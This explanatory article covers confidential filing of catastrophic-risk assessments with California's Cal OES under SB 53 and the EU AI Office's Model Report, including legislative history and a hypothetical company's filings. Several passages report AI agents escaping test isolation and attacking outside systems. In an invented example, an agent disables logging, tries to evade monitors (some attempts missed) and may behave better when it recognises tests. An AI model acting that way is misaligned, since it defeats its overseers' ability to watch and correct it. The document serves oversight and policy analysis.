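# Confidential submission of catastrophic risk assessments to government authorities

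## What is filed, with whom, and where the duty came from

Some AI rules require companies that build highly capable models to send a government authority their findings on how those models could cause harm on a very large scale. The rules shield these confidential filings from general publication. The two main versions operate in California and the European Union. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 statute, the largest developers send summaries of certain assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. In the EU, companies that have signed a voluntary Code of Practice give a longer document, the Model Report, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

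The arrangement exists because developers have evidence of a model's dangers that outsiders cannot see, including unreleased versions, test results and logs of what the model did when engineers gave it tools and network access. Much of the safety testing still happens inside the companies, as Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and outside evaluators have limited access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". One safety researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

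Publishing everything would close that gap, but it would have drawbacks. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester through one step of making a pathogen could also help someone who wants to make one. A description of where a company's monitoring fails could help a thief, and competitors would be interested in all of it. The California Legislature relied on the first of these concerns when it made the filings confidential, finding in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that they may contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if the public could read it.

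### Three channels

Developers now pass on what they know through three channels, and a single test result can go through more than one. The table compares the channels. The Californian rules in it come from the statute, and the European ones come from *EU AI Act* (2025), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Channel | Audience | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports, such as system cards | Anyone | California: before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Intended uses and restrictions; from the largest developers, also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
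| Confidential filings of risk assessments | Cal OES or the AI Office | California: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; EU: before the model goes on the market, with later updates | California: a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; EU: the model's design, the assessment of systemic risk, outside evaluators' reports |
| Incident reports | California: Cal OES; EU: the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | California: within 15 days of discovery; EU: staggered deadlines according to severity | What happened, when, and why it qualifies |

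SB 53 lets a developer meet its publication duty with a system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model to describe the model's tests and known limits. The largest developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a standing account of how they find and manage catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe the nature of the redactions.

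SB 53 exempts both incident reports and risk filings from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask a state body for its documents. Unlike the risk filings, an incident report concerns something that has already happened. California's threshold for reporting is also high. Of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report, three require actual harm: death or injury resulting from stolen or tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury resulting from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

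A near miss can therefore fall outside incident reporting. Advocates of tighter regulation complained about this in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Cal OES would most likely learn of such a near miss, if at all, from the periodic risk summary, and only if the developer's own assessment covered it.

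### What a risk assessment is

A developer begins a risk assessment of a frontier model by writing down which dangers it will test for and what level of ability would count as alarming. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes company policies for these assessments as usually pairing tests for dangerous capabilities with tiers of safety measures planned in advance, so that a given result triggers a given response.

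For biological weapons, a developer might set its threshold at the point where a model gives an untrained person the help that an expert would give. It then measures the model's capability with automated question sets, specialists who judge its answers, and longer tasks. In June 2025, TIME reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on a key evaluation. Such a score does not establish how dangerous the model is, because passing a test is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work, so someone has to argue from the test result to the actual risk. If the developer decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, watching for suspicious use, or restricting access. Red-teamers then try to defeat the safeguards. Finally, the developer judges how much risk remains and whether it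 is low enough to go ahead.

The EU's Code formalises much the same sequence. According to Latham & Watkins, for each systemic risk a provider gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, evaluates the model, models how the harm would unfold, estimates the risk and monitors what happens after release. It then compares the result with tiers of acceptable risk it defined beforehand and must justify its conclusion.

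Two companies with identical scores could reach different conclusions, since each sets its own thresholds and makes the final decision. The measurements are not very reliable either. Kumari reports that Anthropic argued in a paper dated 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model can refuse a direct request but comply after the user gradually changes the context. Officials who rely on a high refusal rate could therefore overestimate how safe a model is.

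California's statute settles which dangers count. A **catastrophic risk** has to be both foreseeable and material, and it has to come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. What the developer does must threaten to play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

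- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both halves of the definition. A model that helps with a nerve agent poses no catastrophic risk under the statute unless harm on that scale is foreseeable, and a slow accumulation of small frauds would not qualify however large the total. The Legislature also excluded risks from information that is already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in the value of shares. The EU's term, **systemic risk**, is looser and has no casualty threshold. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose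 models that have a significant impact because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### Use inside the company

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it has released the model. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except when the main purpose is to let the third party develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore finish training a model, use it to write code across the firm and run experiments for the next model, and lend it to outside testers, all without deploying it. No transparency report is due during that time, and rivals, customers and officials may not know that the model exists.

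Models can also be dangerous before release. They often run with weaker safeguards during internal tests, because testers want to see what they can do at full strength. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations its models got round the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

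Companies also use their models to build better models, and some researchers fear this loop could come to run without human input, which they call recursive self-improvement. Much of that work would happen before any release. Cuéllar, Singer and others made a similar case for looking inside companies in California's 2025 expert report. As TIME summarised it, concerning behaviour might first emerge in how companies test and deploy systems internally.

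This is why the words "development, storage, use" matter in the definition of catastrophic risk. They extend it to models that have never been released. The Legislature also required each large developer's published framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents its oversight mechanisms. So the public can read how a developer intends to assess internal use, but only Cal OES receives the summary of what the developer found.

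### Who has to file

In California, only large frontier developers must send Cal OES the summaries of internal-use risk. A developer falls into this group if it trains a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Frontier developers with less revenue still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

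The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although a provider may contest the presumption. A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in both places would fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties but would not have to file anything with California. A company with billions in revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and never sells it would generally have to file with California but not submit a Model Report in the EU, because that report is due before a model goes on the European market.

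Neither number measures danger directly. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could put other capable models below it too. Industry associations objected to the revenue threshold before the bill passed, arguing that small firms can also build risky models. The Legislature required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

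### How the duty arose

The first American duty of this kind came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which in October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California had meanwhile tried something stronger. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed outside safety audits, a shutdown mechanism and clearer legal liability on the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three experts to lead work on an alternative. That work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose how they handle risk and others get the means to check. Its eight principles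 call for publication, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not for confidential filing of risk assessments.

Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the report, and the bill at first would have made assessments of internal use public. Shortly before passage, legislators replaced public disclosure of those assessments with confidential summaries to Cal OES, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the analysis prepared for the Assembly floor. It also lists the removal of independent audits due to start in 2030 and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

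Anthropic backed SB 53, including its private summaries, but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that Cal OES would have to guard the documents against criminals and foreign adversaries. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Cal OES now runs an online portal that accepts both the summaries and incident reports.

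The EU's AI Office published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties started on 2 August 2026, so for the first year developers filed with an authority that could not fine them.

A year after SB 53 became law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described it as a way to generate evidence for later rules while the technology changes too fast for detailed ones. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's office proposed strengthening it in the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. The proposal includes state safety standards, mandatory independent testing through training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency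 shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the plan would shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants a bill passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. As of 4 December 2026 none of this is law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

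## California's summaries of risk from internal use

California's requirement to file risk assessments is a single sentence, section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment" of the catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk at length but did not define a summary, an assessment, internal use or a reasonable schedule, and how much Cal OES learns depends mostly on those terms.

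### The sentence, phrase by phrase

A developer must give Cal OES "a summary" and can keep the assessment itself. Legislators did not specify the summary's length, form or contents, though they did set required contents for the act's other reports. In the public transparency report on a released model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Incident reports must include four items. An official reading a confidential summary therefore has fewer requirements to check it against than a member of the public reading a transparency report.

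The summaries probably must include results, since a summary that leaves out what the assessment found hardly summarises it, and legislators told courts to construe the act liberally. A lawyer could still argue that legislators asked for results when they wanted them, because the act lists results separately from assessments in its requirements for the public report. The sentence requiring the summaries also does not specify how detailed a finding must be, so "risk remains low" would count as one.

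Because subdivision (d) covers "any" assessment, a developer cannot choose which of its assessments to summarise. The public report covers only assessments that the developer conducted under its published framework, but subdivision (d) has no such limit and does not specify who must have conducted the assessment. On its face, it covers a one-off study by a safety team, and perhaps one by an outside contractor.

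The word "any" in subdivision (d) can also mean "if there is one", and the subdivision contains no duty to assess anything. That duty comes indirectly from the requirement that a large developer describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and then comply with the framework. A developer that promises an assessment before every major internal rollout breaks the law if it skips one, but it could instead promise to assess internal use when it sees a need, which would commit it to very little. If it made no assessment in a given quarter, it does not seem to have to send Cal OES anything, not even a note saying so. Cal OES then cannot tell whether the developer made no assessments or failed to file.

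The duty to submit summaries probably covers assessments that found no catastrophic risk. In the provision that sets up the filing portal, legislators described the same documents as summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which includes assessments with reassuring results. A developer might try to narrow the duty further by arguing that catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable and material, so an assessment that found no such risk was not an assessment of catastrophic risk, but the portal provision's wording makes this argument weak.

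The phrase "resulting from internal use" is harder to interpret. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's development, storage, use and deployment of a model, but subdivision (d) mentions only use. The theft of model weights from a company's servers looks like a risk of storage. It is also unclear whether a model is in "internal use" while engineers evaluate it. This matters in practice because OpenAI's models got around their isolation during such evaluations. Most developers acting in good faith would presumably treat an evaluation with tools and network access as use, but a cautious lawyer could advise otherwise.

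The duty also applies when a company runs a model in-house that it sells to others, perhaps with fewer safeguards. That is internal use, and an assessment of it belongs in a summary.

The act sets a default schedule of one summary every three months but gives no start date. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so a developer on that schedule presumably owed its first summary around the end of March. The act also doesn't specify whether each summary should cover only new assessments or also repeat those still in force. Covering only new ones seems more natural, but then a risk that the developer assessed only once would appear in only one summary.

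A developer may replace the default three-month schedule with its own by notifying Cal OES, which has no power to approve or reject the new schedule. The only regulations Cal OES may write concern federal substitutes for California's incident reporting. Because only the Attorney General can sue over a missing filing, the Attorney General would have to bring a case before a judge could decide whether a yearly schedule is reasonable. The judge would have the three-month default as a benchmark.

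A developer could argue that because new assessments come with new models, its schedule should follow model releases rather than the calendar. It may well be right, since a summary sent before each major internal rollout would reach Cal OES when it could be most useful. But the word "reasonable" doesn't favor that schedule over an annual one.

The sentence ends with "written updates, as appropriate". Grammatically, these updates most likely concern the schedule, so a developer that changes its timetable must tell Cal OES. On a looser reading they concern the summaries, and a developer that discovered something serious mid-quarter might have to write again.

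### What the sentence replaced

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill twice in 2025, and this duty changed more than almost any other between the two hearings. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, covers the earlier text. That text required a large developer to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use, though the developer could make the same redactions that the act now allows in published documents. It also had to state its schedule for posting these assessments, "specified in days", in its published safety protocol, so anyone could have checked the website to see whether the developer was late.

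Staff supported the duty because it covered risks that emerge before a model's release. They wrote that publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public understand and prepare for those risks.

At that stage, Senator Wiener was still strengthening the bill. He agreed to extend the publication duty to assessments of "dangerous capabilities", meaning a model's capacity to do things like conduct or assist in a cyberattack. These assessments would not have had to consider whether more than 50 deaths were foreseeable. He also agreed that the first time a model crossed a danger threshold set by its developer would count as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days.

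The amendments of 5 September removed or changed most of this. The committee staff's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries, merged the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk, limited critical safety incidents mostly to events that cause actual harm, and removed the threshold trigger.

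Together, these changes have a larger effect than any one of them suggests. Suppose an unreleased model crosses its developer's own threshold for cyberattack capability. Under the July amendments, the Attorney General would have known within 15 days. Under the act as passed, the state may not learn of it until the next periodic summary, and then only if the developer's assessment counts as a catastrophic risk assessment and the summary mentions the threshold.

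Developers now also send their schedule to Cal OES privately and need not include it in their published framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a filing is overdue. Staff did not explain why legislators chose a summary over a redacted version of the full assessment, or why they settled on three months. In July staff wrote of a "holistic transparency framework", but in September they expected the bill to give "some insight and scrutiny". They also noted that some advocates may not have had time to revise their positions, because the amendments appeared in print only late the previous week.

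The industry associations that called the three-month schedule unnecessary were commenting on this September draft, which already allowed a developer to choose another reasonable schedule. They did not mention that option in their letter. They also worried about security, which the draft addressed only with a general instruction to Cal OES to take all necessary precautions.

In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. Its examples were its Responsible Scaling Policy (its voluntary safety policy) and its system cards, which are public documents. Neither is a regular report to a government on how the company uses its models in-house, so on this point the bill required something new.

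### What a summary can draw on

A developer that follows its own framework should have plenty to summarise. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased weights. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". This last requirement means the company must make a dated decision about internal use, presumably with written records, and an assessment of internal use would most naturally come from that decision.

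AI companies use models internally as agents that write code and launch experiments. Engineers oversee these agents through logs, automated monitors and limits on their access. A model circumvents this oversight if it switches off a log, conceals what it is doing or obtains access that nobody gave it. An assessment would estimate how often the model tries to do these things, how often the monitors catch it, and how much it could do before a person noticed.

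OpenAI has described safeguards for its Astra model that would produce evidence of this sort. It introduced monitoring of the model's complete working record, including its written reasoning, and a mandatory "alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cal OES would want to see the result, although OpenAI's description does not establish that the company treats the gate as an assessment of catastrophic risk under the act.

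Transparency reports already disclose much of the evidence on models that customers can buy, so the confidential summaries mainly cover what is not made public. That includes models not yet released, models the company decides never to sell, and uses unavailable to customers, such as running a model with its safeguards off or giving it write access to the company's research systems.

It is unclear whether a large developer must publish a summary of its internal-use risk assessments or only submit it confidentially. The developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk from the model that it conducted under its framework, and the framework must cover internal use. Read literally, these requirements could oblige the developer to publish a summary of its internal-use assessment once it releases the model. But in September, committee staff described such assessments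 as removed from public disclosure. Until a court or the Attorney General interprets the requirements, each developer decides for itself whether to publish.

### The filing route

Developers reach the portal through a link or QR code on Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, titled with SB 53's formal name. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which handles cybersecurity for Cal OES, hosts the page. The California Department of Technology, which is reviewing the act's definitions, sends filers to the same place.

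In August 2026, the Cal OES page reproduced subdivision (d) in full but gave no template, guidance on length or list of the form's fields. It also repeated a legislative finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, though neither the page nor the Legislature sets a standard for the summaries.

In May 2026 Cal OES used the same page to enrol state, local and tribal bodies in a network for sharing cybersecurity information. A summary about a model's ability to help make a pathogen therefore goes first to a cybersecurity unit, and Cal OES may share it only with staff who have a specific need to know.

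No count of the summaries received appears to be public. Cal OES gives none on its filing page and is not required to produce one. From 1 January 2027 it must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but legislators did not include the summaries in that report. The public may never learn how many large developers file, how often they file, or whether any have stopped.

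A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, whereas summaries are due on a schedule that the developer may have written itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The report to Cal OES must state whether the incident involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later.

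### What developers have said

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on 19 December, introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities. Of these risks, sabotage and loss of control are the most relevant to internal use. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how often it would file with Cal OES or what a summary would contain.

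The company's new framework is its compliance document for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further. OpenAI similarly uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under the California act. It describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

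As written, subdivision (d) covers "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whichever policy prompted it. If it covered only assessments under the compliance framework, a company could study internal use under its voluntary policy and send Cal OES nothing.

OpenAI wrote its framework for both California and the EU's Code of Practice, and the framework uses the European term "systemic risk". Its categories include harmful manipulation, which matches none of the kinds of incident in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. One internal assessment may therefore contain findings that belong in a Californian summary and others that do not, and the developer has to decide which to include.

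METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an example framework for a hypothetical developer (METR, 2025). It lists "internal use risk reports" under a separate heading, next to the reports on models for sale. A developer that adopted this structure would at least tell the public that it writes such reports.

### An invented year and two invented summaries

Larkfield is an imaginary company with revenue well above $500 million. It sells a frontier model called L1, is developing a successor called L2, and follows the default three-month schedule.

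| Date in 2026 | At Larkfield | What it files or publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Safety staff finish assessing how engineers use L1 in-house | Nothing yet |
| 31 March | First quarter ends | Summary to Cal OES on L1 |
| 8 May | Safety staff assess L2, and managers approve it for use across the company | Nothing yet |
| 30 June | Second quarter ends | Summary to Cal OES on L2 |
| 14 July | An L2 agent switches off logging on a research cluster, and engineers notice nine hours later | Possibly an incident report, due by 29 July |
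| 3 August | Safety staff finish a new assessment of L2 | Nothing yet |
| 1 September | L2 goes on sale | Public transparency report on L2 |
| 30 September | Third quarter ends | Summary to Cal OES of the August assessment |
| 31 December | No assessment since August | Apparently nothing |

The July event is a critical safety incident only if L2 used deception to get round Larkfield's monitoring and did so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Larkfield's staff conclude that the agent turned off logging to make a slow job run faster and did not try to hide it, so they file no incident report. Cal OES's first chance to learn of the event is therefore 30 September, 78 days after it happened and a month after L2 went on sale. If Larkfield had told Cal OES in January that it would file every six months, the date would have been 31 December, 170 days after the event.

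What Cal OES hears on that date depends on how Larkfield writes its summary. These are two versions for the same August assessment.

| | Bare summary | Informative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal use of Larkfield's frontier models | L2, which 900 engineers use as a coding agent with write access to the research cluster; about 40 agents run overnight unattended |
| Risks considered | Catastrophic risk as defined by law | Evading Larkfield's control, and cyberattack without human oversight; biological risk last assessed in May |
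| Method | Evaluations under the published framework | 400 tasks in which the agent could finish faster by disabling a log or monitor; an outside firm ran 100 more |
| Result | Risk remains within acceptable limits | The agent tried to disable oversight in 11 of the 400 tasks and 3 of the outside firm's 100; both rates fall below Larkfield's 5% threshold, but its monitor missed 2 of the 11 attempts |
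| Events | None mentioned | The nine hours without logging on 14 July, with the cause |
| Response | Appropriate safeguards are in place | Unattended agents lost write access; a second monitor now runs on separate machines |
| Doubts | None mentioned | L2 may recognise some tasks as tests and behave better in them |

Every statement in the bare version could be true, which matters because the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Larkfield could also plausibly argue that the bare version is "a summary" of "any assessment" and that it arrived on time. Cal OES would learn from it that an assessment took place and that the company was satisfied with the result, but it could not ask a sensible follow-up question because it would not know that L2 had an unattended night shift or that a monitor had failed.

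The informative version would fit on a page or two and contains no model weights or hazardous recipes. Its most sensitive line describes the two missed attempts, which would interest anyone hoping to misuse L2 from inside the company. Confidentiality exists to protect details like this. Larkfield could have posted everything in the bare summary on its own website.

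## The European Union's Model Report

Larkfield's bare summary would not satisfy the EU's Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists what signatories must put in a Model Report, including a minimum number of sample outputs from each test. But signing the Code is voluntary, and the binding law behind it does not expressly require anyone to submit a risk assessment.

### What the AI Act requires on its own

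Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or after it becomes clear that it will. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) reasons that companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they should estimate the total in advance and notify then.

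The short notification gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Officials learn that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk has to send more, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, and its other duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

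Article 53 requires technical documentation for every general-purpose model, including small ones. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office only on request.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. Only the incident reports must go to the AI Office without a request. A provider could apparently comply with the article's wording by carrying out a thorough assessment and keeping it until an official asked for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from all providers of such models, but acknowledges that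 the guidelines are not legally binding.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, does not appear to have changed any of this. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main changes postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are in a different part of the Act, and banned some kinds of AI-generated sexual imagery.

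### Who signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Fewer companies file Model Reports than signed, because that chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Some signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, may never train such a model.

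On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign, as the French law firm UGGC Avocats noted in *AI Act* (2025). DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either.

Signing the Code makes it simpler to show compliance. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. A company that does not sign has to show by "other adequate means" that it meets the same articles, and has to report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with the Code's. It also warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply.

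A non-signatory therefore files something, but the guidelines do not specify what it must contain for each model or when it is due relative to release. Meta could send one account of its safety practices that covers several models, and the AI Office would then have to ask for the test results for a particular model.

### The contents of a Model Report

Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) governs the Model Report and sets out its contents in five measures.

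Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe in general terms how it built and trained the model, what the model can do and tends to do, and what tools and access the model has. The signatory must also explain how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must describe each version on sale or in use, including versions used inside the company with fewer safeguards. It must also set out the principles the model should follow and the topics the model should refuse, and supply the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

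Measure 7.2 covers the report's main argument, the reasons for proceeding. The signatory must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and show that it left a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, testers missed some of its capabilities, or someone gets around the safeguards. It must also explain how it reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

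The developer must then name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. Larkfield might write that its case for L2 depends on its monitor catching at least 80% of attempts to disable oversight. In the August tests the monitor caught 9 of 11, or 82%, so officials could see that one more miss would have put it below the threshold.

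A developer might instead argue that its model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Some company safety policies contain marginal-risk clauses, which let the company relax its own limits when competitors release comparable models. The AI Office addressed these clauses on 17 July 2026 in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs to keep them applying the Code consistently. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the Office said companies may rely on the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure.

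Measure 7.3, on the documentation of risks, demands the most material. Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The developer adds any other risks that its own search finds. For each risk, it reports an estimate, which may be a word such as "moderate" or the probability of a given amount of damage in euros. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers push the model to its full ability.

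The signatory must hand over all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests and how the model compares with humans where a comparison exists. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. L2 tried to disable oversight in 11 of 400 tasks, and five random samples would include at least one of those attempts only about 13% of the time. For a 95% chance, officials would need to see about 95 of the 400. Two other requirements partly address this. The signatory must include any particular record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and must send a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks.

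The same measure covers safeguards and their limitations. On security, the signatory names the attackers it aims to keep out, which must include at least insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Government hackers could have far more resources, and the signatory has to decide whether to count them among the "other expected threat actors". It must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans.

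Under Measure 7.4, the signatory supplies any available reports from independent evaluators who took part in testing and from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the signatory has to justify this under one of the Code's two exceptions. Otherwise, it explains why it chose its evaluators. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly how much access they had, which gives officials one account that hasn't passed through the developer.

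Measure 7.5 extends reporting beyond the individual model. A signatory must tell the AI Office about anything in its work that materially changes the risks the Code covers. The measure's examples include a new way of improving capabilities, a much more efficient architecture, written reasoning that humans find harder to read, and techniques that make it practical to spread training across many sites. Some of this information would be very valuable to competitors. It could also matter to officials unfamiliar with the model, since cheaper training would let more companies build dangerous systems below the compute threshold.

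The Code lowers these demands in some cases. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. A signatory can also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and it knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The signatory may then be excused from regular updates and from publishing a summary. A model that went on sale before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the reference model, so a developer could compare a new model with one on which the AI Office has no report.

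### When the report must arrive

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and if it sends, without delay, an interim report containing the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape (Measures 7.2 and 7.5). The signatory may redact only what it must under the national security laws that bind it. Trade secrets therefore stay in the report, although the EU's secrecy rules restrict what officials may do with them.

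A signatory must update its report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. No update is needed if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will go on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

A signatory must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer stands. A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model. So can a new tool, further training or a better testing method. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that, at the Taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could feed into risk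 assessments. That information could give a signatory further reasons to update.

A signatory has five business days to send an updated report, counted from the day the update is "confirmed", meaning the day it receives the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The signatory therefore has some control over when the five days begin. The Code calls for updates "within a reasonable amount of time" but sets no number of days. If the update results from a deliberate change to a model, the signatory must complete it before releasing the change but can deliver it afterwards.

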